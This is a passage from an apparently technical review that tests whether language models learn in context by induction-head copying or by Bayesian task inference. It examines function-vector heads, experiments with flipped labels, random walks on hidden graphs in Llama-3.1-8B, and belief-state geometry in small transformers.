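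They began with a simple circuit in which information flows from each input to its own output, then from all the outputs to the last separator, which also receives the new input. This circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalization and capital cities. Adding connections between examples raised this to at least 90% with ten examples. So examples pick up information from earlier examples in the lower layers (contextualization), and the model combines them at the last separator in the middle and upper layers (aggregation). The same circuits recovered at least 90% of accuracy in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

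The strongest evidence against copying comes from an experiment on the aggregation step. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information flowing from the earlier outputs with activations from different examples of the same task, and the model still gave the right answer. It mostly failed when the replacement activations came from examples with no consistent relationship between input and output. The last separator therefore depends on information about the task from these positions, but not on the particular words there.

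FV heads performed much of this final step. They attend to the earlier outputs, as a head that matches the separator would, which could help explain why they have fairly high induction scores. The two kinds of head would differ mainly in what they write after attending to an example, since an induction head writes the word itself and an FV head writes information about the task.

Text classification may work differently. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 and Falcon models on six datasets with categories such as sentiment. They describe a circuit that summarizes each sentence, adds the summary to the sentence's label, finds the labels of sentences similar to the new one and copies information from them. This is the looser form of the induction rule, in which similar meanings count as a match. Bakalova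 and colleagues consider it a reasonable circuit for classification but doubt that it covers tasks with more varied inputs. They also note that disabling the circuit shows the model uses it but not that it is enough on its own.

#### The type of task and the particular pairs

Some prompts require the model to identify both the general task and a specific pairing. If a prompt includes the fact that Tim plays basketball, followed by a question about Tim, the model has to determine that the answer is a sport and which sport it is. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, calls the general task the schema and the specific pairing the binding, and argues that separate mechanisms handle them.

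To test schema, Kim inserted the output of a late MLP layer from one prompt into another, in nine models of up to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison of eight of these models, activations from a prompt of the same type preserved 114% of the benefit of examples on average, while those from a different type preserved 0.9%. To test binding, Kim replaced the whole residual stream at the last position with that from a prompt where Tim had a different sport. This transferred the specific answer 62% of the time.

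Kim calls this a double dissociation, which would normally require one intervention that changes schema but not binding, and another that does the reverse. The residual stream includes the MLP's output, so the two interventions aren't independent. One measure of success also adds up the probabilities of many words in a category, while the other requires a single exact answer. The different success rates are therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms. Kim describes the schema as the posterior over task types, but doesn't compare it with a Bayesian calculation.

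#### Patterns made of unfamiliar words

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) studies a task that combines an abstract rule with copying. Each example has three words, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB). After the ABA example "dog cup dog", the line "tree pen" should continue with "tree". The words change with every line, so a literal induction head has no occurrence of "tree" or "pen" in earlier lines to match.

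Earlier researchers had found a three-stage circuit for this task. Abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the pattern, such as first or second. Symbolic induction heads then predict the next role in the sequence, and retrieval heads fetch the word that fills it. The model still copies its answer, but a rule about roles determines which word it copies.

Wessel took the outputs of these heads on prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one example or none. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2-2B.

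| Prompt and intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| One example | 17% | 57% |
| One example, all three stages patched | 88% | 93% |
| No examples | 1% | 8% |
| No examples, last two stages patched | 56% | 73% |
| No examples, function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector added, retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 29% |
| Function vector added, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |

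The increase from 17% to 88% overstates how much of the rule was transferred. The two prompts shared their final example and their last line, so the patched retrieval heads could carry the answer itself. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. A better test used ten-example prompts with entirely different words and patched only the symbolic induction heads. In Llama 3.1-8B, this raised accuracy to 83% on ABA, the same as with matching words. In Gemma 2-2B, the effect was 69% as large as with matching words, so its heads seem to carry some information about particular words as well.

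The function vector results show how the two mechanisms can work together. The vector supplies the rule, and the retrieval heads use it to choose a word from the current line. Removing the retrieval heads eliminates most of the benefit, even though the rule is still available. Wessel also found that the leading heads were largely the same with one example as with ten, but their effect on the output grew by up to eight times. This suggests that examples strengthen a circuit already in the weights.

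### Random and flipped labels

Min and colleagues found in 2022 that wrong labels in the prompt often reduced a model's accuracy on classification tasks less than expected. If the model learned the task only by copying or by fitting the input-label pairs in the prompt, wrong labels should badly damage its accuracy. Supporters of the Bayesian account took the finding as evidence for task recognition, since the sentences, the format and the set of labels can all help to identify a familiar task even when individual labels are wrong.

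Suppose, for example, that a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", which could come from either sentiment classification or some unrelated source. Assume that each review and its format are 20 times as probable under sentiment classification, and that sentiment classification gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, while the unrelated source gives each label 0.5. Even a wrongly labelled example then doubles the odds in favour of sentiment classification, because 20 × 0.05/0.5 = 2. A correctly labelled one multiplies the odds by 38.

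A third possibility is sentiment classification with the labels reversed. Only the labels distinguish it from the ordinary task, since the reviews and format are the same in both. With random labels, half the examples favour each version, so the evidence cancels out and the model keeps its prior preference for the ordinary labels. If every label is flipped, each example multiplies the odds of the reversed version by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Even if that version starts with odds of one in a million, it becomes the more probable of the two after five examples.

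A Bayesian predictor can therefore tolerate random labels and still follow consistently flipped ones. A 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, cited by Kim and by Cho and colleagues, found that larger models followed labels that contradicted their usual meanings more readily than smaller ones did. More recently, Bigelow and colleagues saw Llama-3.1-8B switch to rotated sentiment labels after enough examples. So the tolerance that Min and colleagues found is not a general property of language models. But the Bayesian account doesn't by itself predict how a model's size affects the number of examples it needs.

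Copying can also explain some of the tolerance for wrong labels. A head that attends to all the earlier labels makes every possible label more likely, whether or not the examples are correct, and other components can then determine which one the model gives. In Llama 3 70B, Cho and colleagues found that heads passed information about a sentence to its label about equally whether the label was right or wrong. However, the sentence's true category was easier to read at the label's position when the label was right. A wrongly labelled sentence may therefore match a new sentence of the same category less strongly.

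Errors on prompts that contradict known facts are clearer evidence for copying. If a prompt places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a Bayesian predictor with a strong prior should err by answering "Paris". Kim classified the errors on tasks of this kind and found none in which the model directly gave the stored answer. In 72.7% of the errors, the model copied an answer from a recent example.

### Testing whether a task vector is a posterior

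Small transformers trained on known Markov chains can form a vector that represents the posterior over those chains. If a task vector in a large model also represents a posterior, it should strengthen as consistent examples accumulate, stay the same when an example doesn't help identify the task, and represent several tasks when the examples fit more than one.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined how separate examples contribute, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. They first let the last separator attend only to one example and the new input, which gave a separate vector v_i for each example. They then fitted the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum:

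v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

They fitted one set of weights to a batch of prompts. The weighted sum and the actual vector pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples also produced most of the actual vector's effect.

As in the small Markov models, adding contributions from the examples is a natural way to combine evidence. But an attention head computes an average, so ten equally clear examples could give the same result as three, although the posterior after ten should be more certain. Some other part of the model would have to track the amount of evidence. Wessel found that the heads' effects grew with more examples, so the signal strengthens on at least one task, but this doesn't show that it grows at the Bayesian rate.

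#### Ambiguous examples

Wang and colleagues then used prompts in which about two thirds of the examples fitted more than one task. The pair "put: put", for instance, fits both copying the word and giving its past tense, so it provides almost no evidence about which task is intended. The pair "sing: sang" rules out copying, so a Bayesian predictor would rely on it wherever it appeared in the prompt.

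The FV heads also gave more attention to the informative examples. In ten-example past-tense prompts, three informative examples received 32% of the attention to examples when Wang and colleagues blocked communication between parts of the prompt, and 61% when they allowed it. So earlier examples help the model identify the informative ones. In most of the ambiguous tasks (capitalization was the main exception), replacing the examples with ones from another task shifted attention away from the informative positions, while replacing the new input mainly reduced the total attention to examples.

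This selection is evidence against copying by similarity, in which attention would depend on how closely each example resembles the new input. The choice of examples is consistent with Bayes' rule, though Wang and colleagues didn't compare the attention weights with calculated likelihoods. When all the examples were clear, the heads also favoured recent ones, whereas a posterior doesn't depend on the order of the examples if they are exchangeable. Communication between examples reduced this bias in longer prompts but did not remove the dependence on position.

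#### Prompts that mix two tasks

Ambiguous examples test whether a model can find the informative ones, but they don't contradict them. A stricter test would mix clear examples of two tasks, such as six antonyms and four translations. Suppose each example is 19 times as probable under its own task as under the other, and the two tasks are equally probable beforehand. A Bayesian predictor restricted to one task per prompt would give odds of 19², or 361 to one, in favour of antonyms. Simple averaging would give antonyms a weight of 60% and translation 40%.

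Other researchers have reported task superposition, in which a language model given a prompt that mixes tasks assigns probability to the answers of several tasks at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that adding the vectors from separate examples could produce this effect, since the FV heads don't appear to select one task and discard the rest. Such mixing counts against a Bayesian predictor that assumes a single task for the whole prompt, but a predictor whose prior includes documents with several tasks could also give 60% and 40%, so the result again depends on the prior. Later layers may also turn a mixed vector into a more decisive answer, so the mixture in the vector needn't match the final probabilities.

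Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, make the posterior claim more precise. They describe a model's activation, apart from a general average and a contribution from the current token, as a mixture of task vectors whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. If the mixture represents a posterior, each weight should equal the probability of its task given the prompt. They report that this holds approximately for familiar sources in small transformers, and that the weights in an instruction-tuned language model given Bigelow and colleagues' personality questions shifted with more examples as a posterior would. The language model has no exact posterior to compare the weights with.

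A fixed task vector may also leave out part of what a model learns from examples. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that examples change the output of any attention head in the following way:

output with examples = w × output without examples + b

Here w is the share of the head's attention that remains on tokens outside the examples, and b is what the head takes from the examples. A conventional, fixed task vector adds something like b but omits the rescaling by w. Xiong and colleagues averaged both quantities for each task and applied them across the network. Across four models and eight tasks, this generally recovered more of the benefit of examples than fixed vectors did. Fixed vectors worked well on simple tasks such as changing words to upper case, but fell short on problems that required several steps of reasoning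 about the input. Even a perfect posterior over tasks would only identify the task to perform, so it could not by itself explain how examples also change the way the model processes each new input.

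## Random walks on a hidden graph: the direct test in Llama-3.1-8B

The most direct test of the two accounts uses a task in which Llama-3.1-8B reads a random walk on a graph that it never sees. The researchers choose the graph, so they know what structure the model could infer and can work out what a copying head would predict. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). The paper's lead author also led the study of four competing strategies for Markov chains.

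### Sixteen words on a grid

In the main version, 16 common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" occupy random places on a 4×4 grid. A walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour. The prompt is the list of words visited, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Each word is one token.

Accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to the current word's neighbours. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.19, because a word on this grid has three neighbours on average. Arditi (2026) reproduced the experiment in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, and Llama's accuracy reached about 0.90 after about 1,000 words.

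Park and colleagues also looked at how the model represents the words. They averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens of the prompt to get one vector per word. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the words along the top two directions. With enough context, the plot from the later layers looked like the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. In another version, the words formed a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their representations were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite by layer 26.

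To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ_ij A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words form a line and each representation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the line, the three squared distances add up to 3. If the middle two words swap values, they add up to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Lower energy therefore means that neighbours have more similar representations. The energy would also fall if all the representations shrank towards one point, so Park and colleagues repeated the measurement after standardising the vectors, with similar but noisier results.

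In Llama-3.1-8B and four other models, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict valid steps. They suggested that the model learns this structure through an implicit optimisation that lowers the energy. They proved that if the representations minimise the energy without collapsing, their top two principal components are a standard set of coordinates for drawing the graph.

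On this reading, the graph is a latent concept that the model infers from the walk. The arrangement of words is new, so the model could not have recognised it from training. But Park and colleagues did not compare the model's predictions with those of a Bayesian predictor, and the energy is not a posterior probability.

The new structure doesn't necessarily replace a word's existing meaning in the model. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the top two components still showed the usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to predict which days were neighbours on the scrambled ring.

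#### The copying baseline

Park and colleagues considered copying as a trivial alternative. They assumed that a copier scores 1 if the current word has already appeared in the prompt and 0 otherwise. With n words and l tokens of context, they gave the probability of an earlier appearance as

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. It did not follow this curve or a similar one that required two earlier appearances.

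The formula assumes that each word is an independent random draw, but a walk revisits words in a different pattern. On the 25-word grid that Park and colleagues used for this comparison, a walk returns to its starting word after two steps nearly a third of the time, while the formula gives 8%. Every word has exactly one first visit either way, so a walk that makes fewer first visits early must make more later. The formula therefore underestimates copying in short prompts and overestimates it in longer ones.

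Kapl and colleagues avoided this problem when they ran the grid task on models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters. They counted how often the actual walks had already left the current word at least once or twice. They present these counts as showing when copying becomes possible, not as a limit on what a model could know about the graph.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the baseline describes a perfect copier, and a better formula wouldn't fix that. With 16 words, the baseline predicts an accuracy of 0.998 after 100 tokens, whereas Llama needs about 1,000 tokens to reach 0.90. This gap rules out flawless copying after one sighting, but not a copying head that needs many matches before it can outweigh the model's other predictions.

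The accuracy measure also rewards copying. Every step in a walk joins two neighbours, so repeating an earlier step is always valid. A model that has learned only one of a word's four neighbours can score 1 by assigning it all the probability.

### The induction-circuit reply

Arditi argues that an induction circuit is enough to solve the task, because a head that attends to several earlier matches can divide the probability among several neighbours. To test this, he ranked the model's 1,024 attention heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. The accuracies below are approximate, and a dash means he reported no PCA plot.

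| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the prompt | Grid visible in the PCA plot? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

The result for 32 induction heads is the most informative because the grid was still visible, but accuracy had fallen by more than half. If the model's predictions came mainly from the grid-like representations, most of the accuracy should have survived with them. The geometry alone is therefore not enough for good performance.

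The previous-token results say less about which account is right because, as with the Markov chains, both copying and inference depend on these heads.

Accuracy also stayed at about twice chance without the top 32 induction heads, and it kept rising as the prompt grew longer. Weaker induction heads could explain this, since they often compensate for missing ones, but so could a different mechanism. The ablations support the claim that induction heads account for much of the model's performance, which is weaker than Arditi's claim in the conference abstract that performance "can be fully explained" by induction circuits.

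#### How neighbour mixing produces a grid

Arditi argues that a copying model would have representations that look like the graph because previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to the current word's representation. On a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so a word's activations averaged over many visits contain the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours.

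He tested the idea by giving each of the 16 words a random vector e_i of 4,096 numbers, then adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

new e_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i

Before this step, the PCA plot showed no structure. After it, the plot showed a clear 4×4 grid.

A ring makes it easy to see why. Random vectors with thousands of components are almost perpendicular, so after mixing, two words' vectors are similar only to the extent that they share original vectors. With two neighbours per word, each new vector is the word's original vector plus half of each neighbour's. The cosine similarity is 0.67 for adjacent words, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for those further away. PCA then places similar vectors near each other and recovers the ring without any search for the structure that best explains the walk.

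Mixing also favours the same smooth patterns across the graph that appear in Park and colleagues' theorem. Under the theorem, PCA would show these patterns if the model minimised the energy. The PCA plot can't confirm that it did, because simple averaging produces nearly the same plot.

Individual activations in Llama also fit the mixing explanation. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

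Arditi acknowledges several gaps between the simple model and Llama. The simple model adds the preceding word's whole vector, but a real head first passes that vector through value and output matrices, which may discard some of the information. Many heads and MLP layers then transform the result. The simple model also has only one mixing step, whereas Llama has 32 layers.

It is harder to explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Averaging over more visits can't be the whole reason, because the averages use a fixed-length window, and once the prompt is longer than that window, extra text doesn't add visits to each average. Something else in the representations has to change as the context grows. As a possible explanation, Arditi points to a theory in which mixing accumulates across layers and positions.

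He also tested only the 4×4 grid, where repeating a previous step is always enough. Tasks in which the next token depends on a larger structure would be more demanding. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one such test. Removing all induction heads left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters at chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. So induction heads can matter beyond simple repetition, although in these tasks they have to adapt their attention to the context and do more than match one token.

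### Whether the geometry has a causal role

If the grid is only a by-product of the previous-token heads, changing it should not affect the model's predictions. Park and colleagues had already run a preliminary test of this. They took the activation of the last word in the prompt and changed only its top two or three principal components to match the average for another word. They then measured how much probability the model gave to the other word's neighbours.

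| Change to the last word's activation | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Two components | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Three components | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Random vector | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the components instead of changing them. He combined the top two components from ten walks on the same grid into a three-dimensional subspace and deleted it from the activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, but was 89.7% when he deleted a random three-dimensional subspace instead.

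Ransome then combined this deletion with removing attention heads. Without the top 32 of what he calls "copy heads", accuracy was 28%. When he also deleted the subspace, it fell to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. This 8-point loss is smaller than the 20 points lost from deleting the subspace alone, but accuracy was already within about 9 points of chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help with the task.

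Ransome says Arditi found that removing induction heads destroys the geometry, but Arditi found that it survived. Ransome's accuracies for copy heads are close to those Arditi reported for previous-token heads, so he probably removed previous-token heads. If so, his combined ablation shows that deleting the subspace does further damage when the main previous-token heads are missing, but it doesn't test what the geometry contributes without induction heads.

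Both experiments show that the model uses information in these directions, but not that it uses the information as a map, because the same directions also distinguish the words from one another. If the change is made before the induction heads run, replacing the components of "apple" with those of "sand" could make the heads match earlier appearances of "sand". The model would then predict the neighbours of "sand" by copying. Deleting the components could make the words harder to tell apart, which would also make copying less accurate.

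A random subspace doesn't control for this, because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the information that distinguishes the words. A better control would delete three directions that separate the words equally well but don't reflect the grid. If accuracy then stayed near 89%, the case for a map would be much stronger.

### Using the representations for something else

A model that has built a map should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, all instruction-tuned. The words formed grids or lines of 16 or 25 places.

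They first varied only where the walk appeared in a chat. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was at the start of their reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message and the reply had to give the next word. The models' representations reflected the graph about equally well in both cases.

A literal induction head would produce this result. In the second version, formatting markers separate the last word of the walk from the model's answer, so the current token is a marker when the model begins to answer. A head that searches for earlier copies of the current token would therefore search for the marker instead of the last word of the walk. A model with a usable map of the graph would need only the walk's last position to answer.

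In a second task, the walk was followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it. The walk never steps directly from a word to its answer under this rule. On the 4×4 grid, the best accuracy was about 40%. When Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of every word explicitly, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty with the rule itself doesn't explain all the failures.

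Even the 40% may not come from a map. Only eight pairs on a 4×4 grid fit the two-place rule, and the prompt contained six of them. Those six pairs and the test word account for 13 of the 16 words, so guessing at random among the other three would be right a third of the time. For a rule that moves one place down, repeating a random step from the walk is also right 33% of the time.

A word's representation also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues interpret this as a failure to carry the representation over to the new task. Neighbour mixing is a simpler explanation, since a word in the examples usually does not follow one of its neighbours.

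They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. Newer reasoning models may do better, and a model could recover the graph through its written reasoning without using these internal representations.

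Lepori and colleagues describe the representations as largely "inert", meaning present but unavailable for the task at hand. This does not contradict Ransome's result, because activations can help the model take the next step in the walk and still be of little use for a different question about the same graph.

### Mixing a grid and a ring

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to distinguish between the two accounts by mixing walks on two graphs in the same prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts made of 100-token segments, each from a walk on either a 4×4 grid or a 16-word ring, and varied the proportion of segments from each graph. In some experiments both graphs used the same 16 words, so a word could have different neighbours on the grid and the ring. They conclude from three kinds of evidence that the model infers the graphs' structure and copies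 steps in parallel.

#### A preference for simpler graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues to the accuracy curves, with a prior that could penalise complex graphs:

b = b_0 − λ × C

Here b is the log of the prior odds for a graph, and C is the number of bits needed to list its edges. The grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16, which gives 96 and 64 bits. The fitted λ was positive, so the model seemed to need more evidence for the grid than for the ring. The paper argues that an induction head would treat both graphs alike and give a λ of about zero.

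But copying works better on the ring than on the grid. A walk on the ring returns to the same word after two steps half the time, compared with a third of the time on the grid, so a copier finds recent matches more often. A head that finds several continuations also divides its effect among them, so each gains less when a word has more neighbours. Suppose that copying adds 10 to the logits in total, and that all other tokens together have 100 times the weight of one unboosted word. With two neighbours, each gains 5, and their combined probability is 0.75. With four, each gains 2.5, and their combined probability is only 0.33. A model that copies can therefore learn the ring faster without any preference for simple structures.

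The fit can't distinguish between these explanations. It has only two graphs, so λ is just another way to express the difference between their fitted priors, and any other difference between the graphs would also affect it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report no simulation of a copying model on the same walks, which would have shown what value of λ copying produces. In the condition where the graphs shared their words, the fitted b_0 was also the lowest value allowed, which they say may have made λ too small.

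They also found that the model took longer to learn the grid when more of the prompt came from the ring. This follows from either account, because any learner that needs a fixed number of grid steps will need a prompt twice as long if only half of it comes from the grid.

#### Two graphs in the same activations

With equal amounts of both walks and a shared set of words, PCA plots showed the grid and the ring at the same time, in different components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues describe the two structures as occupying orthogonal subspaces and argue that an induction circuit would produce a single blend of them.

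Principal components are always perpendicular, so finding the graphs in different components doesn't by itself show that the model represents them separately. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave measuring the angles between the subspaces for future work.

Neighbour mixing might also produce both pictures. When half the steps come from each graph, a word's average gives equal weight to its grid neighbours' average and its ring neighbours' average. Mixing therefore strengthens both patterns that vary smoothly over the grid and patterns that vary smoothly around the ring. If a word's place on the grid has little to do with its place on the ring, these patterns are largely different, and PCA could show them in separate components. Mixing random vectors on both graphs, as Arditi did for one, would be an easy test, but Kowalyshyn and colleagues report no such control.

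Their energy measurements also fail to support the claimed change. They adjusted the energy for the overall size and spread of the vectors and, like Park and colleagues, treat lower values as better alignment with the graph. The reported value rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. The later value has an uncertainty of 0.076, so the rise may be noise, but the measurements don't show the fall that their account predicts.

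Both values show some alignment, since unrelated random vectors on a ring of 16 words would score about 1.07 on this measure. But adding only 30% of the neighbours' average to each random vector would lower the score to 0.79. The measured values are therefore no lower than weak neighbour mixing would produce.

#### Patching and steering

The last kind of evidence comes from interventions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, one from the grid and the other from the ring, both ending in the same word. They copied the residual stream at the final position from one run (the "clean" run) into the other (the "corrupt" run). They measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the word's neighbours in the clean run's graph, where a value of 1 means it moved all the way.

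| Layer patched | Shift towards the clean graph | Logit contrast for held-out edges |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The near-complete shift at layer 30 is unsurprising. Llama's 32 layers are numbered from 0, so only one layer follows it, and the patched activation already contains most of the clean run's answer, however the model computed it.

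The held-out edges, which are connections in the clean graph that never appeared in the corrupt prompt, were meant to rule out copying. Patching at the later layers favoured these edges, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect goes beyond replaying observed steps.

However, the paper's appendix confirms that only the corrupt prompt was checked for these edges. The patched activation comes from the clean run, in which the model had just read a walk on the clean graph. In 1,400 tokens, each connection appears on average about 29 times in each direction on the grid and about 44 times on the ring. Induction heads in the clean run could therefore have copied the "held-out" connections, and patching would then transfer the result to the corrupt run, so this test doesn't separate copying from inference.

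The steering experiment is harder to dismiss. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation on ring prompts from the average on grid prompts, multiplied the difference by five, and added the resulting vector at the final position of new ring prompts. This produced 45% of the full shift towards the grid. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from shuffled labels produced almost no shift, and subtracting the vector moved the preference away from the grid.

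A shift of 45% doesn't necessarily mean that the model began to prefer the grid. The score compares the average logit of the grid neighbours with that of the ring neighbours. If the model's original preferences for each graph are about equally strong, erasing the preference for the ring would be enough to give 50%. A vector that made the model copy less confidently could do this without encoding any of the grid's connections.

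Kowalyshyn and colleagues found held-out edges much harder to change by steering, which fits this explanation. A walk on the ring gives no information about how the words are arranged on the grid, so the vector would have to supply the missing connections. It may carry some general information about the type of graph, but that wouldn't specify which words are connected.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues could still be right that both mechanisms operate. Arditi's ablations left accuracy above chance, and Ransome found that the geometric directions affect predictions. But copying or neighbour mixing could also explain each result that Kowalyshyn and colleagues offer as evidence for structural inference, and they did not rule this out. They list removing individual heads at the layers where patching worked as a next step.

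### An edge that no prompt contains

A decisive experiment would test a connection that the graph implies but that the model has never seen, either in the prompt or in the source of any patched activation or steering vector. Suppose that the words occupy these places:

| a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | f | g | h |
| i | j | k | l |
| m | n | o | p |

The walk can use every connection except the one between f and g, which it never crosses in either direction. When the walk reaches f, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to g and o. Literal copying favours neither, since neither has followed f. A model that has inferred the grid should give g the higher probability, because g is next to f on the grid.

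Comparing g with o controls for looser kinds of copying. A head that matches similar words might attend to a word that shares neighbours with f and predict what followed it. Along the connections the walk uses, g and o can each be reached from f in three steps by two routes. Each also has three visible neighbours, so they appear about equally often. Copying by similarity should therefore give them nearly the same probability.

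A clear preference for g would be hard to explain by copying. The absence of a preference would be harder to interpret, because the missing step is evidence that f and g aren't connected. A walk of 1,000 words would leave f about 65 times. If f and g were connected, fewer than one in 100 million such walks would avoid g every time by chance. A good Bayesian predictor that allowed for incomplete grids would therefore give almost no probability to the connection.

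The researchers could reduce this problem by starting the prompt with walks on several complete 4×4 grids made of other words, as evidence that the next grid is also complete. Even then, a Bayesian predictor that treats each word's transitions as independent would not favor g, so a negative result would be evidence that the model doesn't infer the grid, but not evidence against Bayesian inference in general.

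If the model did prefer g, removing the induction heads would test the claim that two mechanisms work in parallel. If a separate mechanism infers the graph, the model should still prefer g over o even as it loses its ability to repeat the steps it has seen.

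## Proposals for uniting the two accounts

Both accounts could be right, and they could fit together in several ways. They might describe the same computation at different levels, or a circuit might carry out Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule might instead explain which strategy a model learns during training, or two separate mechanisms might contribute to each prediction.

### Different levels of description

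One proposal relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the procedure it uses. A calculator and a schoolchild can both multiply 12 by 13 and get 156, and the rules of arithmetic explain both answers even though the steps differ. On this proposal, Bayes' rule describes what a model computes from its prompt, and an induction circuit is the procedure. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes accounts of what strategy a model follows from accounts of how its components carry it out, and places induction heads in the second group.

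This proposal best fits Markov chains with independent rows. For these chains, the Bayesian forecast is a smoothed count, and an induction circuit that also attends to the beginning-of-sequence token can compute it. The proposal also accounts for networks that reach similar forecasts in other ways, such as Gibson and colleagues' transformer with uniform attention, which had no induction head.

But a circuit can't be how the model computes the Bayesian forecast if it gives a different answer, and sometimes it does. With the two opposite chains from earlier, for example, the Bayesian forecast after "a b c" strongly favours a, while an induction head has nothing to copy because c hasn't appeared before. So the proposal works only case by case, and each case requires stating the prior, deriving its forecast and checking that the circuit produces it within a stated error.

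It also doesn't follow that the procedure is always an induction circuit. In larger models, few-shot accuracy seems to depend more on function-vector heads.

### Circuits that compute a posterior

A more ambitious proposal is to find the posterior inside the network and trace the components that compute it. Most of this research uses small transformers and artificial data sources.

#### Belief states

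To predict the output of a hidden Markov model as well as possible, a predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. These probabilities are its belief state. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, found that a linear map from a trained transformer's activations recovers these points.

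Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked how attention could compute them. They trained single-layer transformers on a family of sources called Mess3. Each source has three hidden states, a, b and c, and each state favours its own token. In their main example, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. A state emits its own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

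Exact Bayesian updating is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before. An attention layer processes all positions at once, so Piotrowski and colleagues derived the best approximation that adds up separate contributions from each token:

belief ≈ prior + Σ_s [ p(current state | token s) − prior ]

A single token a raises the probability of state a from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. The state may have changed since an earlier token, so the approximation multiplies a token's correction by 0.55 for each step back. After "a a", the sum is 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.15, or 0.75, and the exact belief is 0.73. After a long run of a's, the sum approaches 0.93 but the exact belief approaches only 0.82, because the approximation calculates each token's correction without accounting for the evidence from the others.

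The trained attention head closely followed this formula. Its attention fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back, almost regardless of the tokens at those positions, and the three tokens' value vectors pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The MLP then transformed the result into nearly the exact belief geometry. The match was close when states emitted their own token with probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and weaker outside that range.

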